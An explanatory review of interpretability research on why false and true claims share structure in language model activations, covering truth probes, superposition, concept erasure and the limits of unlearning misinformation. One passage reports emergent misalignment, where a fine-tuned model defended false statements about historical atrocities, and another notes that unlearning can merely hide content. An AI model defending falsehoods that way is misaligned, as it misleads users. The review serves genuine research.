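# Why misinformation is entangled with true content in language model activations, and what that means for removing it

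## What a false claim consists of inside a model, and what removing it could mean

Language models learn from text that contains misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, and they sometimes repeat it. One proposed remedy is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. Misinformation is a difficult target because a false claim shares most of its words, people and background facts with the true statements around it. To process the false sentence "Vaccines cause autism", for example, a model draws on what it learned about vaccines, autism and causes, nearly all of which is true. Researchers call two bodies of content entangled when they share internal structure, so that a change to one changes the other. Whether unlearning can remove a false claim without damaging related true knowledge depends on how much structure they share.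 It also depends on what the claim consists of inside a model and what counts as removing it, neither of which is obvious.

### Activations, parameters and directions

A language model computes, for a given stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). It turns every token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

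new x = x + f(x, vectors of the earlier tokens)

An activation is the vector that the model computes at a particular layer and token. Each layer adds an update to the token's vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because the update also depends on earlier tokens, the vector at the word "autism" comes to carry information about "vaccines" and "cause".

Parameters are the numbers inside the functions f, and a model often has billions of them. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, and they differ from text to text. A prompt that tells a model to play Charles Darwin changes the model's activations but not its parameters. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the parameters, which in turn changes the activations for every later text.

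A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and most researchers assume it corresponds to a direction in activation space. If v is that direction, the dot product v·x gives the strength of the feature in activation x. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of 800 true and 800 false statements to find a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. They could reuse the original probe for models they had only prompted, but they trained a new one for fine-tuned models because changing the parameters can rotate the direction. In one heavily altered Llama 3.3 70B, the cosine between the old and new truth directions was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no rotation.

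### Topic, proposition, truth value, attribution

Take the false claim, its denial, and a report of it. A model may represent four things in these sentences, and they vary separately.

| Sentence | Topic | Proposition | Truth value | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines cause autism" | vaccines and autism | that vaccines cause autism | false | asserts it |
| "Vaccines do not cause autism" | the same | that vaccines do not cause autism | true | asserts it, and so denies the claim |
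| "Some people claim that vaccines cause autism" | the same | that vaccines cause autism, inside a statement about people | false inside, true as a whole | reports it |

Sentences that accurately report someone's false claim are the hardest case for any removal method. Such a sentence is true as a whole but contains a false claim, so a method that looks for falsehood could reasonably classify it as true or false.

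These distinctions are logical, and a model's activations need not reflect them. Some evidence suggests that models separate a claim's content from its attribution. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a small group of directions that changed the answer when copied from one text's activations into another's. The directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, at 87 to 95 per cent of their usual effect across three model families. So the colour is stored in one shared place, whether it is the one Anna believes or the real one. Other directions, at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported Anna's belief or reality. Copying those switched the answer between Anna's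 colour and the real one in every case, and never carried over a colour from the other text.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, 2026) extends the result to fictional, counterfactual and past situations. If the same arrangement holds for claims like the one about vaccines, the claim's content occupies one place whether a text asserts, reports or imagines it, and an edit there would affect all three uses. That is far from certain, because the cups and colours come from the prompt, while a model learns about vaccines in training, and the interventions ran on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The separation is also incomplete, since a probe could still detect from the colour word's activation whether the colour was Anna's belief or the fact.

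The truth of a claim and its attribution interfere with each other more visibly. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, found that models often fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false. The published version tested 24 models with 13,000 questions, and according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, the most recent ones told true from false more than 90 per cent of the time but had trouble with sentences beginning "I believe that". Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, explain convincingly that models can track the belief but answer the question of whether it is true instead. They asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. When X was false, models answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time if their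 written reasoning checked whether X was true, and 75.8 per cent of the time if it did not. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over four verbs of belief.

The source given for a claim also affects how models respond to it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models push back less against a false statement attributed to a textbook than against one attributed to a friend, and that they often don't challenge errors that they can identify when asked directly.

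### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who says "Vaccines cause autism" uses the words to make a claim, while someone who says "The claim that vaccines cause autism is wrong" mentions them to reject it. The difference matters in practice because people who correct misinformation have to repeat some of it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,826 harmful posts with replies that opposed them and found that the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

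They then asked models of the time to distinguish use from mention. GPT-4 misclassified 23.4 per cent of the rebuttals of misinformation as uses of it. When they asked only whether a text was misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 10.2 per cent of the rebuttals. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged texts in 15.8 per cent of the cases where it had confused use with mention, and in 4.5 per cent of those where it had not. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

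Those figures are now out of date, and newer work suggests that the plain cases have become easy. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built 163 pairs of sentences in mixed Hindi and English, 72 of which contrast a slur used against a woman with the same slur condemned. The best classical classifier got both sentences right in 82 per cent of those 72 pairs. A frontier language model made no errors on the whole set, though the researchers call its score an "author-model ceiling" and supply separate code for independent tests. Harder cases remain, such as slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on these slurs, including GPT-4o and other models that are no longer recent. No system reliably agreed with members of those communities, and adding definitions to the prompt changed the models'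 justifications more than their decisions. Both studies concern slurs, so they bear on false factual claims only by analogy.

The distinction between using and mentioning a sentence is also too coarse to capture everything speakers do. A person can read a false sentence aloud, or say it as a joke, without asserting it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) finds that the judgments of most models it tests fit a speaker who asserts only what she believes but may say other things when reading aloud or teasing.

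### Three senses of entanglement

People who call true and false content entangled can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The usual meaning in interpretability research is overlap between directions in activations. Let u be a direction, of length one, that stands for the false claim, and v a direction of length one for something worth keeping, say that vaccines prevent measles. To erase the claim from activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along u:

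x′ = x − (u·x)u

The strength of the useful feature then becomes

v·x′ = v·x − (u·x)(u·v)

The factor u·v is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions are perpendicular, u·v is zero and the useful feature does not change. If u·v is 0.5, the useful feature shifts by half the strength of the erased one. Models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In that case, the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

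Overlap can also lie in the parameters. Many unlearning methods adjust parameters so as to raise the model's loss (its prediction error) on a forget set, the texts to unlearn, and hope to leave the loss on a retain set, the texts to preserve, where it was. Call these losses F and R, and their gradients ∇F and ∇R; a gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. A small step of size η along ∇F changes the retained loss by roughly

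η(∇F·∇R)

If the dot product is positive, the step that damages the false claim also damages retained knowledge. This can happen even where the activations look cleanly separated, because the same parameters process every text.

Claims also depend on each other logically, regardless of how the network stores them. If vaccines did cause autism, much medical advice would be wrong, so removing that claim from a model should also change whatever the model inferred from it. This does not reliably happen. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false capital cities and then on the true ones, and found that the correction restored the facts but not the decisions that depended on them. Even successfully removing a claim may therefore leave its consequences in place.

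Claims also differ in how widely they are spread through a model. A claim is localised if a small, identifiable set of components or directions carries it, and distributed if many carry it, with enough redundancy that losing a few makes little difference. A localised claim isn't necessarily easy to remove, since the components that carry it may also carry many true facts, while a distributed claim may, at least in principle, use directions that nothing else uses.

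### What removal could aim at

A developer who wants to remove the claim about vaccines might want the model to stop asserting it, to stop treating it as true in its reasoning and advice, or to retain no information about it.

A model can assert a claim without representing it as true, as Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments show. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on dialogue in the voice of historical characters, and the model took on the identity in 98.4 per cent of answers. Statements that are false today but that the character would have believed moved by only 0.05 along the model's truth direction, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged on such statements, the model defended them 14.2 per cent of the time. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad misbehaviour.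 There, falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the model defended its false statements 56 per cent of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues note that a probe may track coherence or plausibility rather than truth. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about unlearning, because if training can add an assertion while barely moving it along the truth direction, it can presumably suppress one just as superficially.

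When a model says one thing and a probe on its activations indicates another, the model does not necessarily "know" the truth. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two small models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The probes were often more accurate than the models' answers. For GPT-J on one set of factual assertions, the probe was 71.0 per cent accurate and the model's answers were 50.4 per cent accurate. But most disagreements arose where the probe or the model's answer was uncertain, and only one of the three datasets contained many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong.

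The unlearning literature mostly sorts its goals by how thoroughly they remove information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale that runs from suppressing outputs, through weakening the knowledge inside the model, to "true forgetting", where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. *SoK* (2025) separates removal from suppression, and warns that true removal often means modifying every parameter and may make the model less useful. This scale suits private data or weapons recipes, where the information is accurate and the developer wants it removed, but it suits misinformation poorly because it has no level for a model that retains the claim and treats it as false.

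Two methods come closer. Knowledge editing changes what a model asserts about particular facts, and *Position* (2026) lists it among the practices that researchers too loosely call unlearning. Counterfactual tuning, as *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls it, trains a model to give a substitute answer. That answer is ordinarily a falsehood that covers a fact, but for removing a false claim it would be the truth. Training a model to refuse the subject probably acts on different mechanisms. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the truthfulness direction stays much the same when developers turn a base model into an assistant, while the directions behind refusals change substantially.

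### Why rebuttal needs the claim

Suppose a developer made a model ignorant of the claim, and a parent then typed "do vaccines cause autism?" The model could still parse the words, and it might work out from general medical knowledge that the answer is no. But it would lack the true information that makes up most of a useful reply: *The Lancet* published the paper behind the scare in 1998 and retracted it in 2010, and large studies looked for the link and did not find it. Those facts make little sense without knowledge of the claim.

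The standard of "true forgetting" has the same problem. It compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set, so the result depends on what the developer puts in that set. If it holds only texts that assert the claim, the comparison model will still learn of the claim from articles that debunk it. The developer could add those articles to the set, but that would deliberately delete true knowledge, in addition to any accidental damage.

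Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Position Paper*, propose the opposite of unlearning, which is to train models deliberately on labelled falsehoods. They fine-tuned four models on data that included 1,611 fact-checked false claims, each paired with a correction, which made up 5 per cent of the total. The models' average rejection rate on 200 other false claims rose from 45.8 to 76.0 per cent, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by only half a point. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, also rose, from 40.1 to 52.5 per cent, which suggests that the models were not just rejecting more statements of every kind.

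Rejecting false claims seems to be partly a general skill, so the result does not prove that a model must have been trained on a claim to rebut it. None of the 200 test claims were in the fine-tuning data, and models trained only on health claims still rejected about 65 per cent of political and scientific ones, compared with 84 per cent of health claims. But these models acquired the skill from labelled falsehoods, and an unlearning method that treats every appearance of a false claim as contamination would remove that material.

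### When no single proposition is false

Much misinformation can't be reduced to one false sentence, the target discussed so far. It can distort a true report. During Australia's bushfires, 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them charged over deliberately lit fires, but Facebook posts studied by Tian and Rizoiu claimed there were more than 180 arson arrests. Misinformation can also contain no false statements. Raza and colleagues give the pattern "Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased", which implies that the vaccine caused the deaths. If both events happened, a developer who deletes either one deletes a fact, and the false causal link isn't stated anywhere in the text.

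Vague sourcing has a similar effect. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compares paragraphs of misinformation that two models wrote on request with neutral paragraphs they wrote on the same five topics. Phrases such as "some experts", "many residents" and "in recent months" appeared about once or twice in each misleading paragraph and never in the neutral ones. These phrases take the place of specific people and dates that a reader could check.

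The third example sentence, "Some people claim that vaccines cause autism", is an accurate report in an encyclopaedia article about the controversy. In a post that goes on to list symptoms and invite parents to draw their own conclusions, the same sentence spreads the claim without committing the writer to it. The topic, proposition and truth value are the same in both cases. Only the surrounding text differs, so a removal method that works sentence by sentence cannot distinguish them.

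## Theory: why training gives false and true content shared structure

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token, whether the text is true or false. If a false claim shares structure with the true statements around it, the causes must be the statistics of the text and the limited size of the model. Researchers study these causes mostly in toy models, which are networks small enough to analyse in full. The evidence therefore comes largely from artificial features, simple facts and arithmetic, and hardly any of it from real misinformation.

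### Why features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a bottleneck and then rebuild it. If x is the list of n feature values, and W is a matrix with m rows, where m is smaller than n, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the m-dimensional space of h. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

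How the network represents five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features are active. When they are always active, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80 per cent of the time, the network represents four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

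Storing another feature lowers the loss, but when space is limited it also makes directions overlap, so that one active feature produces a weak false reading on its neighbours, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference adds little to the loss when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because overlapping features seldom appear together and the ReLU can cut off the weak readings. Most facts are sparse in this sense. Most texts, for example, mention neither vaccines nor autism. This suggests that training favours superposition in language models, although Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

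Whether features packed into shared dimensions can be recovered depends on the decoder. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This matters for removal because a linear probe may fail to find content that the model's later, nonlinear layers can still use.

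In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, how much related features overlap depends on how much room the network has. Features that occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, because interference does the most harm when both are active. They get directions close to each other only when there isn't enough room. With still less room, the network merges them into one direction for their sum and loses the difference between them. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. The merged case would be the worst for a developer who wants to remove a claim, because the model would have no separate direction for it.

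Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) strengthen the case for overlap in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained similar networks on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage, and found that interference between related words can help the network rebuild them. For instance, "December" helps it rebuild "Christmas". The network could barely rebuild "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, made the clusters clear again.

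It is therefore reasonable to expect related content to overlap in language models, which have limited space to represent it and are often trained with weight decay. But the networks in these experiments recorded only which words were present, not their order. Their results concern overlap between topics and provide little evidence about overlap between a claim and its denial, which use nearly the same words.

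### What removal costs when directions overlap

A small example shows the cost. Let t be a direction of length one for the topic of vaccines and autism, and u a perpendicular direction, also of length one, for whatever distinguishes the false claim from its topic. Suppose the claim itself has the direction

c = 0.6t + 0.8u

The cosine between c and t is then 0.6. Now take a true sentence on the same topic, with activation 2t, and erase c from it:

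2t − (2t·c)c = 2t − 1.2(0.6t + 0.8u) = 1.28t − 0.96u

The true sentence has lost 36 per cent of its topic component and now contains a negative amount of u, having contained none before.

The developer could erase only u instead. This leaves the true sentence unchanged but reduces the false sentence 2c, which is 1.2t + 1.6u, to 1.2t, which has 36 per cent of the original squared length. Since what is left is the topic, it may be harmless if the model only has to stop asserting the claim, but the erasure fails if the model should retain no trace of the false sentence.

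In general, if ρ is the cosine between the two directions, erasing c multiplies the topic component by 1 − ρ². Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, derive the same factor for the squared length of what survives. They also show that a different kind of linear map can remove c and keep t exactly, unless the two are parallel. In the example, this map leaves t as it is and turns u into −0.75t, so that the two parts of c cancel. But it distorts other sentences whose activations contain u. An activation of t + u, for example, becomes 0.25t. The map also lengthens some activations, in the worst case by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

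| Cosine between claim and topic | Topic component lost by erasing the claim's direction | Smallest possible worst-case stretch if the topic is kept exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 7.09 |
| 1 | 100% | impossible |

The example assumes that the claim and the topic each have a single direction, that the developer knows both, and that an activation is simply their sum. It also assumes that true sentences contain no u, which is probably wrong for the sentences that matter most. "Vaccines do not cause autism" expresses nearly the same content as the claim, so it may well contain a lot of u, in which case erasing u would also damage the rebuttal.

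Samanta and colleagues tested the geometry on small networks in which two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions. Erasing B's direction raised the average error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, a method that stops any linear classifier from reading a concept while changing the activations as little as possible, raised it to 0.044. Training only the output layer to stop outputting B did not affect A, but it only hid B. In a larger set of such networks, restoring one offset raised the score for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train as well, restoring the offset no longer worked, although more flexible predictors could still find some information about B.

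The trade-off also occurs outside toy networks. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites evidence that linear erasure removes information a task needs, and notes that earlier attempts to keep more of that information gave up the guarantee that no linear classifier can detect the erased concept.

### How a model could come to represent truth

The example doesn't show what u is. It could be specific to one claim, or it could partly consist of a general marker of falsehood that many claims share. Probes find such markers in trained models, which needs explaining because pretraining doesn't include labels for which sentences are true.

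Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that has just read that the moon landing was a hoax can then predict the next sentence better if it expects another falsehood. They trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as the capital of France, and y and y′ are the answers. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the model has memorised the facts and there are very many possible answers, working out which kind of sequence it is reading saves, on the second answer,

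H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. The smaller saving was still enough for a one-layer model to learn a direction that separates true from false. With 99 per cent true sequences, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

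In this mechanism, the model reads a subject and an answer, then adds a trace of the answer it has memorised and subtracts a trace of the one it has just read. The traces largely cancel if the answers match; otherwise both remain and the resulting vector is longer. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges what is left of the short vectors and makes the model more confident in its memorised answer to the next question. A linear probe can separate true from false only after this step.

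If real models do something similar, true and false content would be entangled in a way that the example with t and u does not capture. The activation for "the capital of France is Rome" would partly encode Paris, and the model could classify the sentence as false only because it had stored the true answer. Deleting that fact would therefore also stop the model from detecting the falsehood. In the trained one-layer model, the truth direction also depended on having some falsehoods in the training data. It still emerged when 99.9 per cent of sequences were true, but never when all of them were.

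There is only weak evidence that false statements cluster together in real text, as the theory requires. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they certainly happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict, 0.09 per cent of the time against 0.044. But the labels record how the article presents an event, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event. Such events can therefore cluster in articles that contain no misinformation.

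Ravfogel and colleagues' test on a pretrained model is more persuasive. Llama 3 8B gave the correct completion of a factual statement about 4.5 times less probability when the two preceding sentences were false than when they were true. Adding the model's truth direction to its activations tended to raise that probability, even after false context. All the sentences were about which language a person speaks. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible mechanism among several.

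For misinformation, the most important limit is that the toy data defines the true answer as the one that appears most often with its subject. A popular myth that outnumbers its corrections would count as true by that standard. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models can tell what is true from what sounds true. It gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked them about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility during pretraining, and more training did not steadily make them better at telling the two apart.

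### Who is speaking

The account of Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't rely on cues from style or source, but real text is full of them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models use these cues. Sources that tend to be right share features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model can predict their text better by grouping them into what the paper calls a persona. When the model reads a prompt, it infers which persona fits and continues the text in keeping with that persona.

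They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A linear probe could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65 per cent. Fine-tuning on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 31.7 to 58.0 per cent, as rated by humans, and fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 6.7 per cent. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers moved the score only from 54.2 to 59.4 per cent, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 30.7 per cent. The evidence that fine-tuning made the model generally less truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the model more truthful. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may also have occurred because "no" is often the right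 answer there.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled the sources directly. They invented arithmetic operators, gave each a true and a false meaning, and trained small transformers on equations from named agents. When some agents were reliable on every operator, the model predicted that a mostly reliable agent would also be right about an operator that agent had not used in the training data. When each agent was right about a different set of operators, this generalization failed, and the model even predicted that the most reliable agent would be wrong. Interpretability researchers have since studied models trained on wrong answers and found features that resemble personas.

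The finding most relevant to removal is that probes could read both the true and the false answer from the small model's activations before it answered. They recovered the true answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and the false answer in 79 to 96 per cent, whether or not the agent was reliable, but did much worse on answers to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model works out both answers and then picks one according to the persona. If so, fine-tuning a model to be truthful could succeed by changing only which answer it picks. That would explain why such fine-tuning generalises so easily, but the model would still compute the false answer.

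### When falsehood is consistent

Both accounts need text that gives the model some sign of what to expect. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training favours correct answers when there is no such sign. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, so that the wrong solutions formed a coherent system. He then measured

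share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that just reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50 per cent.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against a coherent false rule | The same, solutions of equal length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
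| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution scored nine points above what its frequency would predict when the errors were random, but had no advantage when they followed a coherent rule. In the coherent case, the false solutions were slightly shorter, and models give shorter texts more probability, so the scores slightly below 50 do not indicate a preference for falsehood. The smallest models' very low scores against random errors are also partly an artefact, because these models spread probability over solutions that never occurred in training.

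In the current version of his paper, Krestnikov retracts much of what its title suggests. He had argued that models favour truth because a correct system is easier to compress than a mass of unrelated errors. His evidence was pair accuracy, which measures how often the correct solution beats one particular wrong one. Pair accuracy rises when the probability of error is split among more wrong answers. When he used two false rules instead of one, it rose from 47 to 79 per cent, while the correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. He now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

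The deciding factor seems to be whether the model can predict the error. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was between 54 and 57 per cent when the wrong answer was picked at random, and between 43 and 45 per cent when a single digit in the problem determined it. Even in the second case, the correct solution remained more probable than the specific wrong one that the rule selected. Krestnikov cannot tell whether these models moved towards the false answer or were just less sure of the correct one. The result on coherent rules also has an unexplained exception. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct, the correct solution's share was 55.6 per cent.

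Frequency easily overrides all this. When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, rising to 90 per cent at 80 to 20. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result at equal frequency. Models trained on a mix of original paragraphs and versions that consistently replaced each name with another, such as France with Japan, did not prefer the originals, though that test lacked a proper control for length.

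### What arithmetic cannot show about misinformation

In these experiments, a small model learned a coherent false system about as well as the true one. The mathematics supports the claim that predicting text does not by itself penalise falsehood when the falsehood is regular. It does not establish that a model learns a conspiracy theory with consistent villains and a consistent story in much the same way as it learns medicine.

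The even split was the best possible prediction, because every problem had one correct and one wrong solution and nothing in the text indicated which was coming. A model that gave the correct solution a probability of 90 per cent would have predicted its training data worse. Claims about vaccines, by contrast, come with names, styles and publications attached. Both the persona account and that of Ravfogel and colleagues imply that a model would use such context to distinguish true text from false. It could then learn the system of false claims thoroughly and still treat it as something that only certain people say.

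A false rule for factoring is also isolated, because it contradicts little besides the correct solutions to the same problems. The claim that vaccines cause autism contradicts large population studies and much of the other training text about both subjects. Those conflicts might make the claim harder for a model to learn as true, or the model might store the claim alongside the contradicting information without representing any conflict between them. In the exception in Krestnikov's results, the false step sat inside otherwise correct working. That is compatible with the first possibility, but one unexplained case is weak evidence.

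Experiments in ordinary language suggest that a model can learn a false answer more fully than it learns the answer's consequences. Tian and Rizoiu found that models trained on false documents chose the false answer to a direct question in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. In a game that depended on the same fact, however, their choices shifted by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. Commercial models are also trained further after pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that base models may reproduce factual errors from their training data, and that later training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

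Finally, Krestnikov measured the probabilities of solutions but did not measure activations. A model that gives equal probability to a true and a false system could have two separate sets of directions, or one shared set plus a switch between the two systems. A developer could remove the false system far more easily in the first case.

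## Probes: how truth value is encoded across topics

Researchers usually use linear probes to study how a model arranges true and false content in its activations, which output probabilities cannot show. These studies mostly use short statements about cities, word meanings or sums, and few use anything close to real misinformation.

### Training a probe, and what its success means

To train a probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activation from each vector x and then fit a list of weights w, as long as x itself, so that

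p(true) = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. This is logistic regression, and w is the truth direction. They fit w on 70 per cent of the statements and test it on the rest.

A simpler method skips the fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as the truth direction:

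δ = mean(true) − mean(false)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer the difference in means because logistic regression can miss the direction of truth. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training examples, so if another feature overlaps with truth and varies in those examples, the probe direction w tilts away from that feature. In their tests, the two methods were about equally accurate, but editing activations along the difference in means had more effect on the model's answers.

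Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A probe that scores near 0 is also informative, because it ranks almost every pair backwards.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in the test data. It doesn't show that the model uses this information. The weights w belong to the probe, and no later layer has to compute w·x. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) treats information about a concept as necessary for using it, which doesn't imply that a model with the information uses it.

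A probe can also separate true statements from false ones by their wording instead of their truth value. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" in small models. Without a full stop, the last token is the answer itself, so a probe can tell the sentences apart by that word alone. Such sentences gave an average AUROC of 0.534 at the embedding layer, before the model does any computation. With a full stop, both sentences end in the same token, and the AUROC at that layer is 0.5, which is chance.

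### Negation and the second direction

The LLaMA-2 models that Marks and Tegmark studied appeared to encode truth similarly across topics. The direction along which activations for statements about cities varied most also separated true from false statements about several other subjects. This separation reflected more than how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated translations of Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was −0.89.

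Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier set of truth probes failed on sentences containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark report. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the one that separated true from false negations of those statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained these failures by finding two directions instead of one, in models from several families. A general direction separates true from false in all sentences. A second direction depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated, and separates true from false one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. Let s be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. If g is the general direction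 and p the polarity-dependent one, the part of the activation that varies with truth is roughly

x = s·g + s·q·p

A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences learns g + p. For a true negated sentence, x is g − p, and the probe's score is

(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

This is negative whenever p is longer than g, so the probe labels true negations false. Vicidomini measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated sentences.

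The product s·q is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences with "Australia" in place of "France". So p may only reflect whether two things are associated, and Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature that behaves this way. Vaccines and autism are mentioned together in a lot of text, much of which denies any link. A probe that mostly detected association could score "Vaccines cause autism" as true and its denial as false, though none of these studies tested such a pair.

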